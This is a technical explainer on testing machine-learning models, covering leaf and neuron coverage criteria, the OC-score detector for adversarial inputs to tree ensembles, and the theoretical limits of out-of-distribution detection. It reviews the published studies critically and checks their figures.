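Training data normally covers every leaf, because the algorithm creates leaves by splitting groups of examples, and each part must contain at least one example. (CatBoost's trees can have empty leaves, some of them unreachable, because by default all nodes at the same level use the same test.) Full leaf coverage by the training set therefore doesn't show that a model has been tested thoroughly. Coverage by a separate test set is more informative, because those examples may miss some of the rarer leaves.

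Leaf coverage can expose a fault that random tests miss. The altered ensemble from the last section adds 1,000 to the output inside one untested box. It passes every test, but no test reaches the leaf with the value 1,000. A tester who checks leaf coverage can find this leaf and choose an input that reaches it, which reveals the fault.

This works because a single leaf causes the problem. If the problem comes from a combination of leaves, full leaf coverage can miss it. Suppose one tree has leaves A and B, and another tree, which tests a different feature, has leaves C and D. One input that reaches (A, C) and one that reaches (B, D) cover all four leaves. If the ensemble adds its leaf values and outputs 5 for both inputs, the outputs for (A, D) and (B, C) must add up to 10, but they could be 4 and 6, or −95 and 105.

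Covering every pair of leaves would prevent this, but it is harder. The 20,600 housing examples visit 28 pairs each, for a total of 576,800 visits, or an average of about 20 for each of the 28,672 pairs. But the visits won't be evenly spread. If two trees both split mainly on income, few or no examples will reach a high-income leaf in one and a low-income leaf in the other.

Some of the missing pairs are unreachable, but fewer than 30,000 quick comparisons of boxes can identify them, unless the input domain has rules that tie features together. If a reachable pair is missing from the tests, any input in the overlap of its boxes will cover it.

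Full pair coverage can still miss a failure that depends on three trees. Suppose three trees each test a different yes-or-no feature and add 1 for a yes or 0 for a no. The model raises an alarm if the total is 3. These four inputs cover all 12 pairs of leaves:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | 2 |
| yes | no | yes | 2 |
| yes | yes | no | 2 |

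None of them raises the alarm. The only input that does, with three yeses, isn't among the tests.

We could require the tests to cover every group of three leaves, but another failure might depend on four. The number of groups to cover also grows quickly with group size. The housing ensemble has up to 1,835,008 groups of three leaves from different trees. Each example covers 56 of them, so its 20,600 examples can cover at most 1,153,600. Groups of eight are complete output configurations, and the examples cover at most 5.3% of those.

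### Choosing tests from a decision tree

Silveira, Durelli and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Test Data Selection by Leveraging Decision Tree Structures*, used leaf coverage to choose tests, building on work by Santos and colleagues (2021). Their first criterion, decision tree coverage, requires the tests to reach every leaf of a single tree, so they picked one random example from the dataset for each leaf. For their second, boundary value analysis, they moved the feature values of these examples to just above or below the thresholds on the path to the leaf.

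Silveira and colleagues used the trees only to choose the tests, then ran them on a k-nearest neighbours model, which labels an input by a vote among the three most similar training examples. Across 16 datasets, the model's median accuracy was 91% in ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a random part of the data for testing. It was 63% on the tests chosen for leaf coverage and 52% on the boundary tests. They regard tests as more effective if the model scores lower on them, since those tests reveal more mistakes.

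Picking one example per leaf gives rare cases the same weight as common ones, so the lower scores don't mean that the model is wrong more often in ordinary use. Suppose one leaf receives 90% of all inputs and ten others receive 1% each. If the model passes the test for the first leaf but fails five of the other ten, it scores 6 out of 11, or 55%. Weighting each result by the share of inputs that reach the leaf gives 95%, which is a better estimate of the model's accuracy, although one test per leaf is still a very small sample.

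Some leaves may also contain only unusual cases. For a dataset on the survival of 306 cancer patients, the tree had 104 leaves, with an average of fewer than three patients each. Taking one patient per leaf for testing removes about a third of the data and may leave no similar cases for training. Another weakness of the boundary tests is that the altered inputs have no recorded answers. If an altered input keeps the original example's label, the model may be right to disagree with it.

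Silveira and colleagues also tried mutation testing, in which a tester makes small changes to a program and checks whether the tests detect them. They changed comparisons and thresholds in the trees, one at a time, to produce 12,333 altered trees. For each one, they searched the dataset for an example that it labelled differently from the original. They found none for about 2,425 of them, or 20%, so these trees agree with the original on all the available data but may differ from it elsewhere. Most differed only in having "<" instead of "≤" in one comparison, which matters only if a value is exactly on the threshold. About 150 had a different change.

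### Coverage criteria for neural networks

Ordinary code coverage is of little use for a neural network, because almost every input runs the same code for multiplying and adding numbers. As *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) points out, the decision logic comes from training data rather than from a programmer. In 2017, Pei and colleagues introduced a testing tool named DeepXplore and suggested counting the network's neurons, or units, instead, a criterion they called neuron coverage. Researchers have since proposed dozens of alternatives, which Guo, Tao and colleagues review in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025).

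The table shows the simpler coverage criteria for a network with N neurons. A neuron's training range runs from the lowest to the highest output it produced on the training data.

| Criterion | What a test can cover | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | A neuron, if its output exceeds a threshold t | covered neurons / N |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | One of k equal sections of a neuron's training range | covered sections / (k × N) |
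| Neuron boundary coverage | The region below or above a neuron's training range | covered regions / (2 × N) |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | The region above a neuron's training range | covered regions / N |
| Top-k neuron coverage | A neuron, if it is among the k most active in its layer | covered neurons / N |

We can try some of these criteria on the small network from an earlier section, whose two units compute max(0, x) and max(0, x − 5). The network outputs the first unit's value minus twice the second's. A single test at x = 6 makes both units positive, so it achieves 100% neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.

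Suppose the training inputs ran from 0 to 10, so the first unit's training range is 0 to 10 and the second's is 0 to 5. If we divide each range into ten sections, 14 well-chosen tests between 0 and 10 cover all 20 sections. A test at x = 11 takes both units above their ranges, which gives a boundary coverage of 50%. This is the highest possible score, because neither unit can output less than 0. Someone who sees only the 50% can't tell whether the remaining regions are untested or unreachable. None of these tests shows the output of −990 at x = 1,000.

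*Testing Deep Neural Networks* adapts MC/DC by treating the neurons in one layer as conditions and each neuron in the next layer as a decision. In the basic version, called sign-sign coverage, we take a neuron a in one layer and a neuron b in the next. To cover this pair, we need two tests for which:

1. a changes sign, which for a ReLU means switching on or off;
2. every other neuron in a's layer keeps its sign;
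3. b changes sign.

The score is the number of covered neuron pairs divided by the number of neuron pairs in neighbouring layers. Three other versions replace one or both of the sign changes with a large change in value. In a wide layer, many neurons usually change sign between two ordinary inputs, so a tester may have to construct suitable pairs of inputs. Checking an existing test set is also slow, since 5,000 tests form about 12.5 million input pairs.

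Surprise adequacy measures how unusual an input's internal activity is compared with that of the training data. We first record the outputs of a chosen group of neurons, called a trace, for each training example. One version of the score for a new input is:

surprise = d₁ / d₂

Here d₁ is the distance from the input's trace to the nearest training trace in the class that the model predicts, and d₂ is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one in any other class. If d₁ is 2 and d₂ is 8, the surprise is 0.25. If d₁ is 6 and d₂ is 3, the surprise is 2, so the input is much less typical of its predicted class. To measure coverage, the tester chooses a maximum surprise, divides the range below it into equal buckets, and counts the buckets that contain at least one test. Full coverage requires both ordinary and very unusual inputs.

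Another criterion, NLC (short for "neural coverage"), measures how much the neurons in a layer vary, separately and together. The covariance of neurons i and j is the average, over all tests, of the product of their differences from their own means. For each layer, NLC adds up the sizes of all the covariances, ignoring their signs:

NLC = Σᵢ Σⱼ | cov(i, j) |

This sum has no fixed maximum, so no value means that testing is complete. It can also fall when we add a test, because a neuron's variance goes down if its output on the new test is within about one standard deviation of its mean.

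Other criteria follow activity across several layers. *NPC* (2022) uses training data to identify the neurons that matter most for the network's decisions, and links them into paths. One of its two criteria is based on which of these neurons the tests cover, and the other on how active they are.

### Full scores and empty ones

A useful criterion should be hard enough to separate good test sets from poor ones, but still possible to satisfy. Neuron coverage is often too easy to satisfy. In one early study, about 25 random inputs were enough for nearly full coverage.

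Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, found a similar problem in language models. They tested seven criteria on transformers, mainly BERT, T5 and Llama-2, with 110 million to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the average scores for sets of 5,000 ordinary texts that the models classified correctly.

| Criterion | BERT | T5 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 100% | 99.1% | 96.6% |
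| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 83.0% | 70.1% | 37.1% |
| Multisection coverage, 10 sections | 99.6% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| Multisection coverage, 100 sections | 93.0% | 87.3% | 87.5% |
| Boundary coverage | 49.6% | 49.7% | 45.0% |
| Causality-aware coverage | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.7% |

Causality-aware coverage counts the connections between neurons for which the tests provide statistical evidence of a causal effect. With 5,000 texts, it stays below 3%, whereas neuron coverage with a low threshold is full or nearly full. For Llama-2, the same texts give 97% or 37% neuron coverage depending on the threshold, so a target such as "90% neuron coverage" is hard to interpret unless the threshold is also given.

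A high score doesn't require varied tests either. Ren and colleagues made another set of 5,000 texts by slightly altering at most 500 originals. This set still reached 100% neuron coverage in BERT with the lower threshold.

Ordinary variation would explain most of the boundary scores if the reference set was about as large as the test set. Each covered region means that a neuron has gone outside the range seen in the reference data. Suppose both sets contained 5,000 texts from the same source. A neuron's highest output among all 10,000 texts would be equally likely to come from either set, so we would expect a boundary coverage of about 50% from chance alone. With 5,000 more texts of a similar kind, we would expect 10,000/15,000, or 67%. The scores in the table are between 45% and 50%, and they rose to between 62% and 70% when Ren and colleagues added 5,000 texts designed to fool the models.

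Finer criteria can have too many cases to record. In a layer of 1,000 neurons that are each on or off, groups of three neurons have about 1.3 billion possible states, and paths through three such layers have 8 billion. Ren and colleagues left out both types of criteria because they took too much computation. The finest criterion would count whole activation patterns, but as with output configurations, each test can cover only one, and nearly every new input may produce another.

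### Whether coverage tracks faults

Early tests of neuron coverage relied on the idea that exercising more of a network should reveal more errors. But in 2019, *Machine Learning Testing* noted that it was unclear how criteria based on a network's structure related to its decisions. That year, Dong and colleagues published *There is limited correlation between coverage and robustness for deep neural networks*, and Li and colleagues warned that structural criteria "could be misleading". In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues asked whether neuron coverage was a meaningful measure, and Shenao Yan and colleagues studied how coverage relates to model quality.

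Guo and colleagues link this criticism to a small drop in publications in 2021. Research picked up again in 2022 with new criteria meant to answer the objections. Guo and colleagues surveyed 89 papers up to April 2025 and still found no consensus on how to evaluate a coverage criterion. Most of the work uses image classifiers, and 50 of the studies use LeNet, a small image-recognition network.

The survey also shows why some of the positive results are hard to interpret. Nine studies added error-causing inputs to a test set and checked whether coverage rose. But adding almost any new inputs can raise coverage, whether or not they cause errors. Five studies avoided this problem by keeping the test set the same size and changing the share of error-causing inputs.

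Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 correctly classified texts and made two altered versions of the set. One contained small changes, such as typing errors, that left the model's prediction unchanged. The other contained adversarial texts, altered until the prediction changed. They added each altered set to the original texts and compared how much coverage rose.

Texts with harmless changes and adversarial texts raised coverage by almost the same amount. Ren and colleagues report an average advantage for adversarial texts of 0.32% in their abstract and 0.28% in their results section. The rounded values in their results table average to a rise of about 4.6 percentage points for the harmless changes and 4.8 for the adversarial ones, a difference of 0.23 points. By any of these figures, nearly all of the rise came from having more texts.

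The difference was small but statistically significant for several criteria, and it was larger in some cases. For models with the same basic design as GPT-2 and Llama-2, adversarial texts raised neuron coverage by 4.1 points at a threshold of 0.75, while harmless changes raised it by 1.9. However, an attack keeps altering a text until the prediction changes, so the adversarial texts may have had more alterations, which could explain the larger increase even if the errors themselves had no effect on coverage.

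The tree ensembles give us reason to expect this weak connection between coverage and errors. Most inputs in unseen output configurations can still get the right answer, so activity that no earlier test produced is poor evidence of a fault. A model can also be wrong on inputs that use only thoroughly tested leaves or neurons, as the alarm example showed.

### Measuring variety and finding new inputs

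Coverage criteria have had better results on a more modest task, measuring how varied a test set is. Ren and colleagues compared three sets of texts: 5,000 different originals, 5,000 texts made by altering a small share of those originals, and a larger set made in the same way. The originals were the most varied and the smaller altered set the least. A criterion passed if it scored the originals highest and the smaller altered set lowest. This happened in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion settings on classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation.

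A second test concerned class balance. A good criterion should give a higher score to 5,000 texts from one class than to 2,500, and a higher score still to 5,000 texts split equally between two classes. The scores followed this order in 30 of the 33 combinations. The failures in both tests came mainly from NLC and from neuron coverage with low thresholds, where scores were often already close to 100%.

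These results are useful, but the differences between the sets were large. A count of distinct source texts would have put the first three in much the same order, and a count of labels would have shown the imbalance between classes. Coverage is more useful when the tester doesn't know where the texts came from or has no labels. Ren and colleagues suggest using it to choose a varied sample for people to label when labelling everything is impractical.

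Coverage can also guide the search for failures. Ren and colleagues started with 1,000 texts and altered them repeatedly, for example by replacing words with synonyms or changing tenses. In the guided versions, they kept any altered text that raised coverage and altered it further. Each method generated 10,000 texts.

| Method | Texts that changed the prediction |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
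| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

Using all three criteria raised the share of texts that caused failures from 15.89% with random changes to 20.45%, a relative increase of 29%. The difference of 4.56 percentage points matches the paper's abstract but not its introduction, which gives 3.35%. Neuron coverage alone found only 15 more failures than random changes did. This could easily be chance, since two runs of random changes would typically differ by about 50 failures if the texts were independent.

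The comparison uses the same number of texts for each method, not the same amount of time. Calculating all three criteria took about 265 seconds. Random changes would need roughly 2,900 more texts to find the additional 456 failures. If a computer can generate and test that many in 265 seconds, guidance has no advantage. On the translation and summarisation tasks, guidance by all three criteria increased the average drop in BLEU, a score for how closely an output matches a reference text, from 7.1% to 10.7%, but the coverage calculations took more than two hours.

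This kind of guidance suits tree ensembles better, because their leaves and pairs of leaves form a short list and we know which inputs reach each one. A tester can choose inputs that reach the uncovered leaves and pairs, instead of generating thousands of inputs and hoping that some raise the score. The chosen inputs are not random draws, so the tester still needs a separate random sample to get the 3/n limit on the failure rate.

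## Can unusual output configurations be used to detect attacks?

Most normal inputs to a large ensemble have an unseen output configuration, so having one isn't a useful warning sign by itself. But some unseen configurations differ from the closest configuration in the training set in only one or two trees, and others differ in dozens. Devos and colleagues use the number of differing trees to look for adversarial examples, which are inputs that the model classified correctly until someone slightly altered them to get a wrong label.

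They hypothesise that a small, carefully chosen change can move an input to a combination of leaves far from any in the training data. On Higgs, a particle-physics dataset, the median change needed to flip a label in an XGBoost ensemble was 0.0051 on any one feature, after they scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1. Random changes of that size usually affect far fewer leaves, so a large shift in leaves may be a sign of a deliberate change.

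### How the OC-score works

Devos and colleagues measure how unusual a configuration is with a number they call the OC-score:

1. Run the training examples through the finished ensemble and store the configurations of those it classifies correctly.
2. For a new input, find the predicted label and the output configuration.
3. Compare this configuration with each stored one that has the same label, and count the trees in which the leaves differ.
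4. Take the smallest count.

Suppose an ensemble has five trees and the new input's configuration is (3, 2, 4, 7, 5). Two stored configurations have the same predicted label:

| Stored configuration | Trees in which the leaf differs | Count |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 4, 2, 5) | 2 and 4 | 2 |
| (3, 1, 4, 2, 6) | 2, 4 and 5 | 3 |

The OC-score is 2. The leaf numbers are only names, so leaf 7 is no further from leaf 2 than leaf 3 is.

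If (3, 2, 4, 7, 1) were also stored but had the other label, the score would ignore it, even though it differs from the new input in only one tree. This matters because an altered input may still share many leaves with its original class. If someone alters an image of a 4 so that the model labels it as a 2, the score compares it only with genuine 2s.

Most leaves favour one class, which helps explain why the altered image should look unusual. Suppose a forest has 100 trees, and every stored 2 reaches at least 90 leaves that favour 2. If the altered image reaches 55 leaves that favour 2 and 45 that favour 4, it must differ from each stored 2 in at least 90 + 45 − 100 = 35 trees. If it instead reaches 85 leaves that favour 2, the guaranteed difference falls to 90 + 15 − 100 = 5 trees. The score can then be high only if the leaves that favour 2 don't normally occur together.

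The published version, *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Perini and colleagues, 2023), proves that inputs in unlikely configurations have higher scores on average. The proof assumes that no two tests in the ensemble are identical and that stored examples are less likely to be near an unlikely configuration than near a more common one. The second assumption already contains much of the conclusion. The theorem also applies to rare normal inputs, so the case for the method depends mainly on experiments.

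### Tests against other detectors

The 2022 experiment used eight datasets and three kinds of ensemble: XGBoost's boosted trees, ordinary random forests, and GROOT forests, which choose their tests to make small input changes less effective. In each round of five-fold cross-validation, Devos and colleagues trained an ensemble on four folds and made adversarial examples from the other.

They made a set of 500 adversarial examples for each of three sizes of input change. For the smallest size, their tool Veritas found the closest input with a different label. The other two sets allowed changes of up to two and five times the median size of the changes in the first set. They mixed each set with 2,500 normal test inputs, except on the small datasets phoneme and spambase, where they used 1,080 and 920 normal inputs.

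The 2023 version replaced these two datasets with California housing and an electricity dataset. It used 500 adversarial examples from each of four attack methods, along with 2,000 normal inputs. Two of the methods search for the smallest change to an input that flips the predicted label, which usually results in a low-confidence prediction. The other two search for changes that produce a wrong label with high confidence. Both versions assume that such small changes don't alter the correct label.

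Devos and colleagues compared the OC-score with four other detectors:

- Model uncertainty measures how close the model's predicted probability is to 50%.
- Local outlier factor checks whether an input has fewer data points around it than its neighbours have around them.
- An isolation forest separates data with random cuts and flags inputs that need only a few cuts to isolate.
- ML-LOO, a method from research on neural networks, sets each feature to 0 in turn and measures how much the effect on the prediction varies.

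The table shows the average AUC (area under the ROC curve) from the 2023 experiment. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random adversarial example a higher score than a random normal input, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. "Low" and "high" describe the model's confidence in the wrong label.

| Detector | XGBoost, low | XGBoost, high | Random forest, low | Random forest, high | GROOT, low | GROOT, high |
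|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC-score | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Model uncertainty | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Isolation forest | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| ML-LOO | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

With all four attack methods combined, the OC-score had the highest or joint-highest AUC in all 24 combinations of dataset and ensemble, ranging from 0.85 to 1.00. ML-LOO was the least consistent, with an AUC of 0.93 for random forests on handwritten digits but 0.04 for GROOT on the ijcnn1 dataset. An AUC of 0.04 means it almost always ranked normal inputs as more suspicious than attacks.

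Local outlier factor and isolation forests examine an input's features rather than the leaves it reaches. They can miss a tiny change because the input is still surrounded by normal data. These detectors did better on GROOT forests, where an attacker usually needs a larger change. On Higgs, the median change was 0.16 for GROOT, about 30 times as large as for XGBoost, and a change of that size can move an input outside the normal data.

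### Why uncertainty misses the larger changes

For a model with two classes, the uncertainty score is:

uncertainty = 1 − | 2p − 1 |

Here p is the predicted probability of one of the classes. The score is 1 if p is 50%, and 0.02 if p is 99%.

The closest adversarial example lies just across the boundary between two labels, so p is usually near 50%. XGBoost is very confident about most normal inputs, so these attacks stand out. For all three kinds of ensemble, uncertainty detected low-confidence attacks slightly better than the OC-score, and it takes almost no extra computation.

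A larger change lets the attacker move well past the boundary, where the model is confident again. On phoneme, the average uncertainty was 0.017 for normal inputs and 0.68 for the closest adversarial examples, but only 0.008 for those with the largest changes. The model was more confident about these wrong answers than about its answers on normal inputs, so the AUC fell below 0.5. The OC-score can still detect such an attack, because leaves that all favour the same class can form a combination unlike any in the training data.

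### Storing fewer examples

Computing an OC-score can take many comparisons. For covtype, a forest-cover dataset, the XGBoost ensemble had 80 trees and the full reference set contained about 417,000 configurations, roughly half for each label. One score therefore required around 17 million leaf comparisons. Devos and colleagues sped this up by giving each leaf a small number, so a processor could compare 32 at once. In the 2022 experiment, a covtype score took about a millisecond on average.

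Storing a random 10% of the configurations reduced the time on covtype by 97%, with barely any loss of accuracy. The loss was also small on the other datasets. Devos and colleagues think the time fell by more than 90% because a smaller set makes better use of the processor's fast memory.

A likely reason for the small loss of accuracy is that a normal input has many similar examples in the training data. Suppose 13 stored configurations differ from a normal input's configuration in at most 8 trees. A random 10% sample has about a 75% chance of keeping at least one of them, so the input's score usually stays at 8 or below. An attack that differs from every stored configuration in at least 25 trees will still score at least 25. Removing stored configurations can raise scores but never lower them, so any threshold for flagging inputs has to be chosen again.

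### Detecting attacks on a car's network

The small computers that control a modern car exchange messages over a shared network called CAN, which lacks important security features. An intrusion detection system can use a tree ensemble to label each message as benign or malicious, but an attacker may alter a malicious message until the ensemble labels it benign.

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tested using the OC-score to detect adversarial messages in *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025). They used a random forest for messages from a 2019 Ford and an XGBoost ensemble for messages from a 2021 Genesis G80. Each model had 254 trees with a maximum depth of 10. They created the adversarial messages by attacking a substitute model trained on separate data, and the tests contained equal numbers of adversarial and normal messages.

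They also built a faster detector called Maverick, which doesn't have to search through the stored configurations for each new message. It trains an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input, on those configurations. The network should reproduce familiar configurations well and unusual ones badly, so Maverick uses the size of the error as its score.

| | Ford | Genesis |
|---|---|---|
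| Accuracy, OC-score | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy, Maverick | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Average time per message, OC-score | 6,299 microseconds | 31,539 microseconds |
| Average time per message, Maverick | 74 microseconds | 56 microseconds |

On the faster versions of CAN, a new message can arrive every 112 microseconds. Maverick can keep up with this, but about 56 messages could arrive while the OC-score checks one message from the Ford, and about 280 while it checks one from the Genesis. Maverick's training took 21 to 199 minutes, but this happens before the system is in use.

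Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani describe the two detectors as mathematically equivalent, but their proof compares an input with its nearest stored configuration, while Maverick compares it with the network's reconstruction. The test results are better evidence than the proof that the detectors agree. The task may have been easy, because both ensembles had an accuracy of 1.000 on unaltered messages.

The OC-score had done much worse in some of Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani's earlier tests. In *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), they tuned its threshold for each of four datasets, but its accuracy was 0.50 on network traffic from the APA-DDoS dataset and 0.56 on the same Ford dataset, compared with 0.97 and 0.98 on the other two. Iceman, the detector they proposed in that paper, scored between 0.98 and 1.00. It uses the verification tool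 VoTE to find regions near known examples where a small change flips the label, and flags new inputs in or near those regions.

It isn't clear exactly what these accuracies measure. On APA-DDoS, the OC-score was right for 100% of positive cases and 33% of negative ones. If "positive" meant an altered message, the accuracy on equal numbers of altered and unaltered messages would be about 67%, not 50%. The figures may instead describe the system's final decision about whether a message is malicious. The AUC was 0.50 on APA-DDoS and 0.38 on the Ford data, so a different threshold would probably not have helped much.

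The results for the Ford might differ so much because the forest had 25 trees in 2024 and 254 in 2025. A smaller forest usually has fewer configurations, so an altered message is more likely to reach one that is close to the training data. But the 2024 experiment also attacked the forest itself instead of a substitute, so the two experiments can't separate the effect of this change from that of the forest's size.

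### Choosing a threshold

A high AUC shows that a detector ranks inputs well, but someone still has to choose the score above which to flag an input. Devos and colleagues acknowledge that this choice may be difficult in practice, and that what counts as acceptable performance depends on how people use the model.

The threshold should come from held-out normal inputs. Training examples would make normal scores look too low, because a stored example's own configuration is in the reference set and so it always scores 0. We could choose a threshold that flags about 1% of the held-out inputs, but we may not be able to match that rate closely, because the OC-score for an ensemble of 50 trees can only be a whole number from 0 to 50. Lowering the threshold by one tree might raise the share of flagged inputs from 0.6% to 1.4%.

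In one part of the 2023 experiment, the threshold was the median score of all the test inputs. This made sense because exactly half of the inputs were adversarial, but the operator of a deployed system doesn't know the proportion of attacks.

If attacks are rare, most flagged inputs may be normal even when the ranking is good. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of normal inputs. Among a million inputs that include 100 attacks, it flags 95 attacks and about 50,000 normal inputs, so only about one flag in 527 is correct. The AUC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on the proportion of attacks. When Devos and colleagues varied the ratio of normal to adversarial inputs from 1:1 to 10:1, the AUC stayed about the same.

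### Unfamiliar attacks and informed attackers

Better detectors than the OC-score may already exist. *Adversarial evasion attacks detection for tree-based ensembles* (Braun, Cohen and Rokach, 2025) describes a method that uses the structure of the trees to learn a new representation of each input, and reports significantly higher detection rates than earlier methods.

But good results on one set of attacks may not carry over to others. Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* (2025), created adversarial examples with a neural network and used them against six other models, four of them tree ensembles. On data from electric-vehicle charging stations, a CatBoost ensemble caught 92% of anomalies before the attack and about 51% under the largest adversarial changes. They found that existing methods for detecting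 such attacks failed without assumptions about the model or the type of attack. Training on a small number of adversarial examples improved detection, but this requires some idea of what an attack will look like.

The OC-score experiments therefore support using the score to rank known kinds of attack above normal inputs, at least for ensembles with enough trees. They don't show how well it would work against an attacker who knows about it. The attacks Devos and colleagues used are designed to make a small change, produce a confident wrong answer, or both, but none is also designed to keep the OC-score low. The same is true of the attacks Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani describe. To get a low score, an altered input only has to share most of its leaves with one stored example that has the wrong label. These experiments don't test whether an attacker can usually achieve this with a small change,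 and Devos and colleagues expect better defences to lead to better counter-attacks.

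## What limits any novelty detector built from training data?

The OC-score is one kind of novelty detector, a procedure that flags new inputs that look different from normal data. Researchers often call this task out-of-distribution detection. A better score might fix some of the OC-score's weaknesses, but other limits apply to every detector that learns only from normal data.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

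A novelty detector flags unfamiliar inputs, but its users usually want to know which outputs are wrong. A model can be right on most inputs in unseen configurations, as in the earlier missing-mass example, so a detector that flagged them all would mostly flag correct answers.

The model can also be wrong on an input that looks completely familiar. Suppose the oldest person in the training data is 94. Learning algorithms normally place thresholds between values that occur in the data, so every threshold on age is below 94. If we change this person's age to 900, every test in every tree gives the same result, so the output configuration and the prediction stay the same. If the original record is in the OC-score's reference set, the altered one scores 0, the lowest possible score.

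Checking each feature's range would catch this error, but not an age of 5 combined with 30 years of work experience if both values occur separately in the data.

Some errors occur on ordinary inputs. If 70% of loan applicants with the same features repay, even the best prediction is wrong for the other 30%.

An input's unfamiliarity is still some evidence that a model will get it wrong. In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) built a statistical model of the features that a neural network extracts from its inputs. The network tended to make mistakes on inputs whose features had a low probability under this model.

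### Every detector has a blind spot

Suppose a detector flags 5% of normal inputs and accepts the rest. A new source that works like the normal one, but discards every input the detector would flag, differs from the normal source because it never produces that 5%. Yet the detector flags none of its inputs. The same is true of any other source that produces only accepted inputs, such as one that repeats a single accepted record.

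A has to include inputs that nobody has seen, as well as inputs from the first of these sources, which are arguably ordinary and probably harmless. If the features are continuous, a detector that accepted only exact copies of its training examples would flag almost every normal input. We can't tell from the normal data whether a new source will produce the unseen inputs in A.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove a related result that holds even if the detector is built with exact knowledge of the normal source. A detector gives each input a single score, and many different inputs usually share a score. A new source can therefore have a different distribution of inputs but the same distribution of scores. The detector then flags the same share of inputs from both sources at every threshold, so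 its AUC is 0.5.

In their example, normal inputs have two features and form a round cloud that is densest in the middle. The detector scores each input by this density, which depends only on the distance from the centre. The new source moves every point onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre, so the scores have the same distribution as before.

A different detector could catch this source, but it would miss some other source. The proof applies to detectors that check one input at a time. Checking inputs in batches can reveal changes that such a detector misses. For example, a hundred points on a line would be easy to recognise together.

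### Why probability models can mislead

Flagging inputs that have a low probability under a model of the normal data has failed badly on images. Zhang and colleagues describe generative models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher probability densities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those in CIFAR-10, so detectors that flagged low densities did worse than guessing.

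One explanation is that the most probable inputs can be atypical. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. But its probability is only about 3 in 10 trillion, and 100 tosses usually give around 75 heads. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes flagging inputs whose probability is unusually low or unusually high. This worked in many of the difficult cases, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also starts from the difference between typical and highly probable inputs.

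Zhang and colleagues think errors in the models are a more plausible explanation, since a source of animal and vehicle photographs should never produce a house number. They show how small these errors can be. Suppose the normal source produces a million images with equal probability and never produces any of 10,000 novel images. A model wrongly gives the novel images 1% of the total probability and the normal images the other 99%, with each share divided equally. Each novel image then has a probability of 1 in a million, and each normal image 0.99 in a million. The model imitates the normal data almost perfectly, yet it gives every novel image a higher probability than any normal one.

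If the normal and novel sources can produce the same images, a more accurate model may be a worse detector. Zhang and colleagues treated a trained image model as the true source of normal images and used celebrity photographs as the novel ones. Scoring images by their exact density under the true source gave an AUC of 0.96. Scoring them with a less accurate model, partly trained on 40,000 images from that source, gave 0.98.

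### When more normal data is guaranteed to help

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, defines when detection is learnable. A method's error must approach the lowest that its class of detectors can achieve as the amount of normal data grows, and it must do so for every pair of normal and novel sources under consideration. If every possible pair is allowed, detection isn't learnable by any class of detectors that can both accept and flag inputs.

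The difficulty comes from inputs that both sources can produce. Suppose one record makes up 10% of normal inputs and 50% of novel ones. The table shows the share of all inputs on which each decision about this record causes an error.

| Novel inputs | Accept the record | Flag the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of all inputs | 0.5% | 9.9% |
| 50% of all inputs | 25% | 5% |

The better decision depends on how common novel inputs are, and normal data contain no information about that.

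Fang and colleagues prove that, even when the two sources never produce the same input, detection is learnable with standard fully connected ReLU networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If it is finite, a large enough sample includes almost everything the normal source is likely to produce, and a large enough network can learn to flag the rest.

A tree ensemble maps every input to one of finitely many configurations, so a detector that uses only configurations seems to meet this condition. It may still need an enormous sample, since the missing mass in the earlier example was about 91% even after 20,000 examples. The normal and novel sources would also have to produce different configurations, and ages of 94 and 900 can share one.

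Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that assuming separate sources guarantees little. If a tenth of all inputs are novel, no method can guarantee an average error below 9% for every pair of separate sources, which is only one percentage point better than accepting every input.

They also identify assumptions that make detection possible. The simplest is a gap between normal and novel inputs. Suppose we know that every novel age is more than 5 years from every age the normal source can produce. A detector can then accept every age within 5 years of a training example and reject the rest. Its only errors are false alarms, which become rarer as the training data fill the normal range.

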